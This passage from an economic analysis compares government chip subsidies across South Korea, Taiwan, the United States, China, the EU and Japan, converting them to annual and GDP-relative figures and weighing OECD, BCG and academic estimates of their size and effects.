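The biggest South Korean numbers are company investment plans. A 2021 industry survey of 153 companies found that they intended to invest $450 billion in the country by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service. The public cost is only the tax revenue the government gives up, plus whatever it spends or lends, though press reports often compare such investment totals with the CHIPS Act.

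A March 2023 South Korean law gave large firms a tax credit of 15% on chip investment and smaller firms up to 25%, plus ten percentage points for extra investment made that year. In February 2025 the National Assembly raised the basic rates for chips to 20% and 30%. A 15% credit on the whole $450 billion of planned investment would cost the government $67.5 billion, and a 20% credit would cost $90 billion. The true cost should be lower, because some spending will not qualify and firms cannot use the credit until they owe enough tax. Memory chipmakers may have to wait, since their profits can disappear when prices fall. In 2024 BCG estimated South Korean incentives at $55 billion, about what a 15% credit would cost on four-fifths of the planned investment.

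The 33 trillion won ($23 billion) package is separate from the credit. The government increased it from 26 trillion won in April 2025, and about 20 trillion won of it is low-interest loans. If the interest rate on those loans is one percentage point lower than a private bank would charge, firms save about 200 billion won a year. Most of the remaining money goes to infrastructure, research and training.

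South Korea also launched a 150 trillion won National Growth Fund in December 2025. Half of the money is supposed to come from private investors and financial institutions. The fund covers AI, batteries and other industries as well as chips, for which the government earmarked about 21 trillion won, some of it as loans.

In January 2026 South Korea's National Assembly passed a special act on semiconductors. It gives the government a legal basis for funding the power lines, water supplies and roads that chip clusters need, and creates a special account to pay for them. The cost will depend on later budgets.

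### Taiwan

Taiwan's legislature approved its current tax credit in January 2023. Firms with an important role in global supply chains can deduct 25% of their research spending and 5% of their spending on new equipment from the tax they owe. The two deductions together cannot exceed half of a firm's tax bill for the year. BCG estimates the benefit at $2.25 billion a year for seven years, or about $15.8 billion in all. Chipmakers have increased their spending since then to meet demand for AI chips, so the total may be higher.

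The credit covers a larger share of spending on research than on fab equipment. A firm that spends $4 billion on research and $10 billion on new equipment earns up to $1 billion for the research and $500 million for the equipment. In the United States, the firm could earn $3.5 billion for the same equipment.

Taiwan's science parks also offer chipmakers subsidised factory buildings, cheap credit and exemptions from import duty. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2021 US government review, which found that Taiwan subsidised 50% of land costs, 45% of construction and facilities costs and 25% of production costs. These shares seem very high next to BCG's $2.25 billion a year. If they are even roughly right, a count based on the tax credit alone misses most of Taiwan's support.

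Taiwan's government also helped create TSMC, which grew out of a government-sponsored research institute in 1987. It supplied about half of the company's $200 million in start-up capital, and the Dutch electronics company Philips and Taiwanese firms provided the rest. Counts that begin in 2014 or 2022 leave out this investment, but including it would hardly change Taiwan's total, since $100 million is less than 1% of BCG's estimate for the current tax credit. The government still owns about 6% of TSMC, a stake worth many times the original investment, but as with the American stake in Intel, the later gain does not change the size of the original subsidy.

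## Putting the programmes on a common scale

The table below converts each programme to dollars at 2024 exchange rates, leaves out private investment and spreads the public money evenly over the programme's duration. The last column divides the yearly amount by rounded 2024 GDP: $29 trillion for the United States, $19 trillion each for China and the EU, $4 trillion for Japan, $1.9 trillion for South Korea and $0.8 trillion for Taiwan.

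| Programme | Headline figure | Public money only | Years | Per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CHIPS Act and tax credit | $52.7 billion | $93.5 billion | 2022–27 (Act), 2026–35 (credit) | $12.9 billion | 0.044% |
| China: Big Fund III | 344 billion yuan | $47.5 billion | 2024–39 | $3.2 billion | 0.017% |
| China: national and local funds | $142 billion | Up to $142 billion | 2014–23 | $14.2 billion | 0.075% |
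| EU | €43 billion | $26 billion | 2023–30 | $3.3 billion | 0.017% |
| Japan (includes AI) | 10 trillion yen | $65 billion | 2024–30 | $9.3 billion | 0.23% |
| South Korea | 33 trillion won | $55 billion | 2021–30 | $5.5 billion | 0.29% |
| Taiwan | $2.25 billion a year | $15.8 billion | 2023–29 | $2.3 billion | 0.28% |

The EU row combines €20.8 billion in approved national aid with €3.3 billion from the EU budget, and the total will rise if the Commission approves more projects. The South Korean row includes only BCG's estimate of the tax incentives, because most of the 33 trillion won package consists of loans.

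The United States offers more per year than Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, but those three commit five to seven times as much relative to the size of their economies. China's position depends on which of its two rows one uses.

### The American row, step by step

Congress appropriated $52.7 billion for six fiscal years, or $8.8 billion a year. Treasury expects the tax credit to cost $40.8 billion over ten years, or $4.1 billion a year. Together they come to $12.9 billion a year. The two periods overlap only in fiscal 2026 and 2027, so this total is a typical annual rate, not the budget for any single year.

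The tax credit is the least certain part of the calculation. If a third of announced investment qualifies, the credit would cost $96 billion over the decade and raise American support to $18.4 billion a year, more than even the larger Chinese figure.

### Big Fund III as spending and as subsidy

Spreading Big Fund III over its 15-year term gives $3.2 billion a year. If the fund instead invested everything within five years and held each stake for ten, chip firms would receive $9.5 billion a year during those five years.

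With a required return of 12% and an actual return of 7%, as in the earlier $1 billion example, the grant equivalent is 28.3% of the money invested, or $13.4 billion. At a required return of 9%, it falls to 12.8%, or $6.1 billion. The ranks below compare the fund with the other five governments in the first table.

| How to count Big Fund III | Total | Per year | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, over 15 years | $47.5 billion | $3.2 billion | 5th |
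| Spending, over five years | $47.5 billion | $9.5 billion | 2nd |
| Grant equivalent, 12% required return, over five years | $13.4 billion | $2.7 billion | 5th |
| Grant equivalent, 9% required return, over five years | $6.1 billion | $1.2 billion | 6th |

Converting to grant equivalents lowers the American figure only slightly, from $12.9 billion to about $11 billion a year. The conversion removes the $9.2 billion that Intel and USA Rare Earth received in exchange for shares and discounts the tax credit for a one-year delay. American support is therefore 1.4 times as large as Big Fund III when both are measured as spending over the fund's first five years, and about four times as large when both are measured as grant equivalents.

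If the fund never recovers any of its money, the whole $47.5 billion is a subsidy and China returns to second place.

### The larger Chinese total

Big Fund III is also only part of Chinese support, so the first table includes BCG's $142 billion. BCG labels this sum "equity funds" and lists local funds and all three phases of the Big Fund under it. Kennedy attributes the sum to the Big Fund alone and dates it to 2014–2023, although the third phase began in 2024. Tom's Hardware reported that the $142 billion excludes the third phase.

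BCG's own label seems the best guide to what its $142 billion covers. The Big Fund's three phases have about $96 billion in capital, which would leave a plausible $46 billion for local funds. If the label is right, adding Big Fund III to the $142 billion counts it twice, and removing it from the 2014–2023 total lowers Chinese support from $14.2 billion to $9.5 billion a year. Neither annual figure includes tax breaks or cheap loans.

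*A New Economic Security Consensus?* (Duchâtel and Sel, 2026), a commentary for the French think tank Institut Montaigne, describes American support as comparable to China's once tax credits are included. It puts the American total close to €100 billion and the Chinese total at €87–140 billion. But the Chinese range covers 2014 to 2024, while the estimate of American fiscal support covers 2022 to 2026. If the full American total belongs to those five years, it comes to about €20 billion a year, against €8–13 billion for China. Some of the American money has not yet been paid out, so the gap in money actually received is smaller.

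### Counting what firms receive

Studies based on company accounts avoid some of these problems. The OECD's 2019 study of 21 large chip firms found more than $50 billion in support between 2014 and 2018, or over $10 billion a year. Every firm received research support or investment incentives. Cheap loans and state shareholdings were concentrated in China.

A newer OECD (2026) database, MAGIC, covers 525 large firms in 15 industries from 2005 to 2024. Chip subsidies averaged just over 2% of revenue worldwide but reached nearly 10% for firms based in China in 2021 and 2022. The OECD reports that chip subsidies have risen considerably relative to revenue in most regions since at least 2020, with large differences between firms.

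Subsidy intensity measures a firm's subsidies as a share of its sales, so a firm with a high intensity can receive less public money than one with a low intensity. A company with $50 billion in sales and an intensity of 2% receives $1 billion, while one with $5 billion in sales and an intensity of 10% receives $500 million.

The ratio also depends on the business cycle. Chip firms received more subsidies in 2024 than in 2023, but the OECD found that their subsidy intensity fell slightly because their sales rose by 30%. The current boom could push it down further even if governments keep increasing subsidies.

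MAGIC leaves out state shareholdings, which probably understates China's figure more than anyone else's. Consider an invented Chinese chipmaker with $5 billion in sales and a $4 billion state shareholding. If the shares earn 7% when private investors would require 12%, the firm gains $200 million a year, or 4% of its sales. A measured intensity of 10% would become 14%. Most American and South Korean chipmakers have no comparable state shareholder, so including equity would change their figures much less.

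### Is China an outlier?

In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) argue that China is not an outlier once they account for the size of its market. They used software to find chip policies in the Global Trade Alert, a database of government measures that affect foreign firms, and then checked the results by hand. They identified 58 policies in 17 countries between 2010 and 2022. By their count, South Korea spent $51 for every $1,000 of GDP and China $42.

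These ratios divide 13 years of spending by one average year's GDP. Per year, that is about 0.39% of GDP for South Korea and 0.32% for China. With average Chinese GDP of $12 trillion, $42 per $1,000 of GDP implies total spending of about $500 billion, more than three times BCG's estimate. The argument that China's spending is ordinary therefore relies on one of the highest estimates of that spending.

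Most of that figure comes from an estimate of provincial spending by JW Insights, a Chinese market research firm. Goldberg and colleagues do not know how JW Insights calculated it, or whether it includes money from the Big Fund, which they count separately. They warn that the Chinese total is only a rough approximation.

The South Korean figure is fragile too, because nearly all of it comes from a $72 billion entry for the Korean New Deal, a broad recovery programme that also funded green energy and digital services. Without that entry, South Korea's spending falls to about $3 per $1,000 of GDP, and China looks very unusual. Adding BCG's $55 billion estimate for the newer chip tax incentives would bring South Korea back to about $40 per $1,000, although much of that support falls after 2022.

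The result is different for the United States, where the $39 billion in CHIPS Act manufacturing money equals about $2 per $1,000 of average American GDP over the same period. Even if China's total were a quarter of what Goldberg and colleagues estimate, it would still be about five times the American figure on this scale. Including the American tax credit would narrow the gap but not close it.

Goldberg and colleagues also tried to detect subsidies without relying on government announcements. They used 17,089 survey responses from chip design firms about orders placed with contract manufacturers between 2004 and 2019. They estimated production costs statistically from prices and quantities, allowing for wages, technology, quality and experience, and treated unexplained cost differences between countries as possible subsidies.

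| Production cost relative to Taiwan | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|
| Japan | −6.8% |
| South Korea | −6.6% |
| China | −6.3% |
| Singapore | −6.2% |
| Europe | −4.9% |
| United States | −4.3% |

China again falls within the normal range, but this is weak evidence about today's subsidies. The data end in 2019 and exclude memory chips. The model measures the cost of producing additional chips, whereas much public money pays for buildings and machines, so it may miss much of the Big Fund's support. The unexplained difference could also come partly from cheap electricity or better management. Because Taiwan is the baseline, any subsidy there lowers the apparent subsidy everywhere else.

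Goldberg and colleagues have a stronger objection to the OECD's 2019 treatment of state shareholdings. The OECD tested each firm's returns separately, year by year. But a venture fund may expect a few large successes to pay for many failures, and a new fab may lose money for years before earning a good return. Counting every weak year as a subsidy can exaggerate state support. On the other hand, the method misses firms that failed before they became large enough for the sample.

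This objection does not affect the 10% intensity for Chinese firms, because MAGIC excludes equity. Critics of that figure have to dispute the grants, tax breaks or loans, as Zhu and Guo do with the benchmark interest rate.

DiPippo, Mazzocco and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reach conclusions closer to the OECD's. Their study *Red Ink*, funded by the US State Department, compares China with seven other economies and finds it distinctive in both its spending and its use of policies that are hard to price. The study's main totals cover all industries, with chips as one of three case studies, so they cannot be used to settle the dispute over chips.

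Kennedy's later CSIS report compares governments' chip support only in dollars. Its section on electric vehicles is more informative because it divides support by sales. On that measure, Chinese support fell from 42.4% of sales in 2009–2017 to 11.4% in 2023. A similar series for chips would be more useful than the dollar comparison.

Much of the disagreement comes from whether support is measured against GDP or against chip companies' revenue. China's economy is about ten times the size of South Korea's, but Kennedy reports that Chinese companies have only 4.5% of world chip sales, against 21.1% for South Korean companies. If both governments spent the same share of GDP, Chinese support would be about 47 times as large as South Korea's relative to chip sales. The true ratio is lower because these sales shares largely omit contract manufacturers such as SMIC, but it is still high enough to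 explain why China's support looks ordinary as a share of GDP and exceptional as a share of revenue.

Subsidies as a share of GDP are a reasonable measure of the burden a government has accepted. For a dispute about unfair competition, subsidies as a share of company revenue are a better measure, because they show how much support firms receive relative to their sales. On that basis, the evidence that Chinese firms receive unusually high support is fairly strong.

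### How much of the fab cost gap comes from incentives?

Another way to compare subsidies is by their effect on where it is cheapest to build a fab. In a 2020 study with the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), BCG estimated that building and running a fab for ten years cost about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and 50% more than in China. It attributed 40–70% of the difference to government incentives.

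If a fab costs $20 billion over ten years in Taiwan and $26 billion in the United States, incentives would account for $2.4–4.2 billion of the $6 billion gap. The rest would remain even if both governments offered the same support.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American industry's lobby, has an obvious interest in this result, and used the estimate in *Global Semiconductor Incentives* (2022) to press Congress for the CHIPS Act money. The paper also attributes 40–70% of "this cost" to foreign incentives, and a reader could mistake "this cost" for the full cost of an American fab. In the example, that mistake would raise the apparent effect of incentives to $10–18 billion.

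The estimate may have been sound in 2020, but it predates the CHIPS Act, and BCG wrote in 2023 that fab economics had "materially shifted". If half of the $26 billion American cost qualified for today's 35% credit, the credit would be worth about $4.6 billion, more than the incentive gap in the example. Other governments have also raised their support, so the United States is not necessarily cheaper now, but the 40–70% estimate is no longer good evidence that America needs larger subsidies.

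### Subsidies and the AI build-out

Private companies provide most of the money for fabs. BCG's 2024 forecast put private investment in wafer fabrication at $2.3 trillion for 2024–2032, or about $256 billion a year, compared with an average of $72 billion a year in 2013–2022. The yearly amounts of public support in the first table add up to $37 billion with Big Fund III as the Chinese row, or $48 billion with the larger Chinese total. Public support therefore equals roughly 14–19% of forecast private investment, though some of the public money pays for research and AI instead of fabs.

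BCG expected the United States to receive 28% of the global investment, or about $72 billion a year. American support of $12.9 billion equals 18% of that.

These percentages are probably too high for the current boom, because BCG made its forecast in May 2024, before much of the recent surge in demand for AI chips. If global investment is 50% higher than BCG expected, the same public money would be 10–12% of the total. Tax credits grow with investment, so a long boom would also make them a larger part of chip support. It would raise their cost when firms could most easily pay for fabs themselves.

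Even when the average is 10–20%, the effect on particular projects can be large. Samsung's grant and tax credit could cover 41–48% of its Texas investment, while other expansions may receive neither a grant nor a credit.

### Subsidies and market share

The OECD estimates that subsidies explain about 22% of the market share gained by firms that grew between 2005 and 2023, and almost 60% for Chinese firms. If a Chinese company's share of the world market rose from 5% to 10%, subsidies would account for about three of the five percentage points it gained.

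This result covers all 15 industries in the database, including steel, shipbuilding and solar panels. The effect in chips could be smaller, because export controls keep Chinese firms from buying the most advanced machines, which money cannot easily replace. It could be larger for mature chips, where access to technology is less of an obstacle and Chinese firms have made more progress.

Subsidies can also help firms in other countries. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that a chipmaker's production cost falls by about 22% each time its experience doubles. Some of that experience comes from foreign producers, perhaps because equipment suppliers and chip designers work with manufacturers in several countries. A company learns about seven times as much from an extra chip it makes itself as from one made abroad, but foreign output is so large that its total effect can be greater. A subsidy that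 takes sales from a foreign rival may therefore lower that rival's costs too, unless export controls or company secrecy stop the knowledge from spreading.
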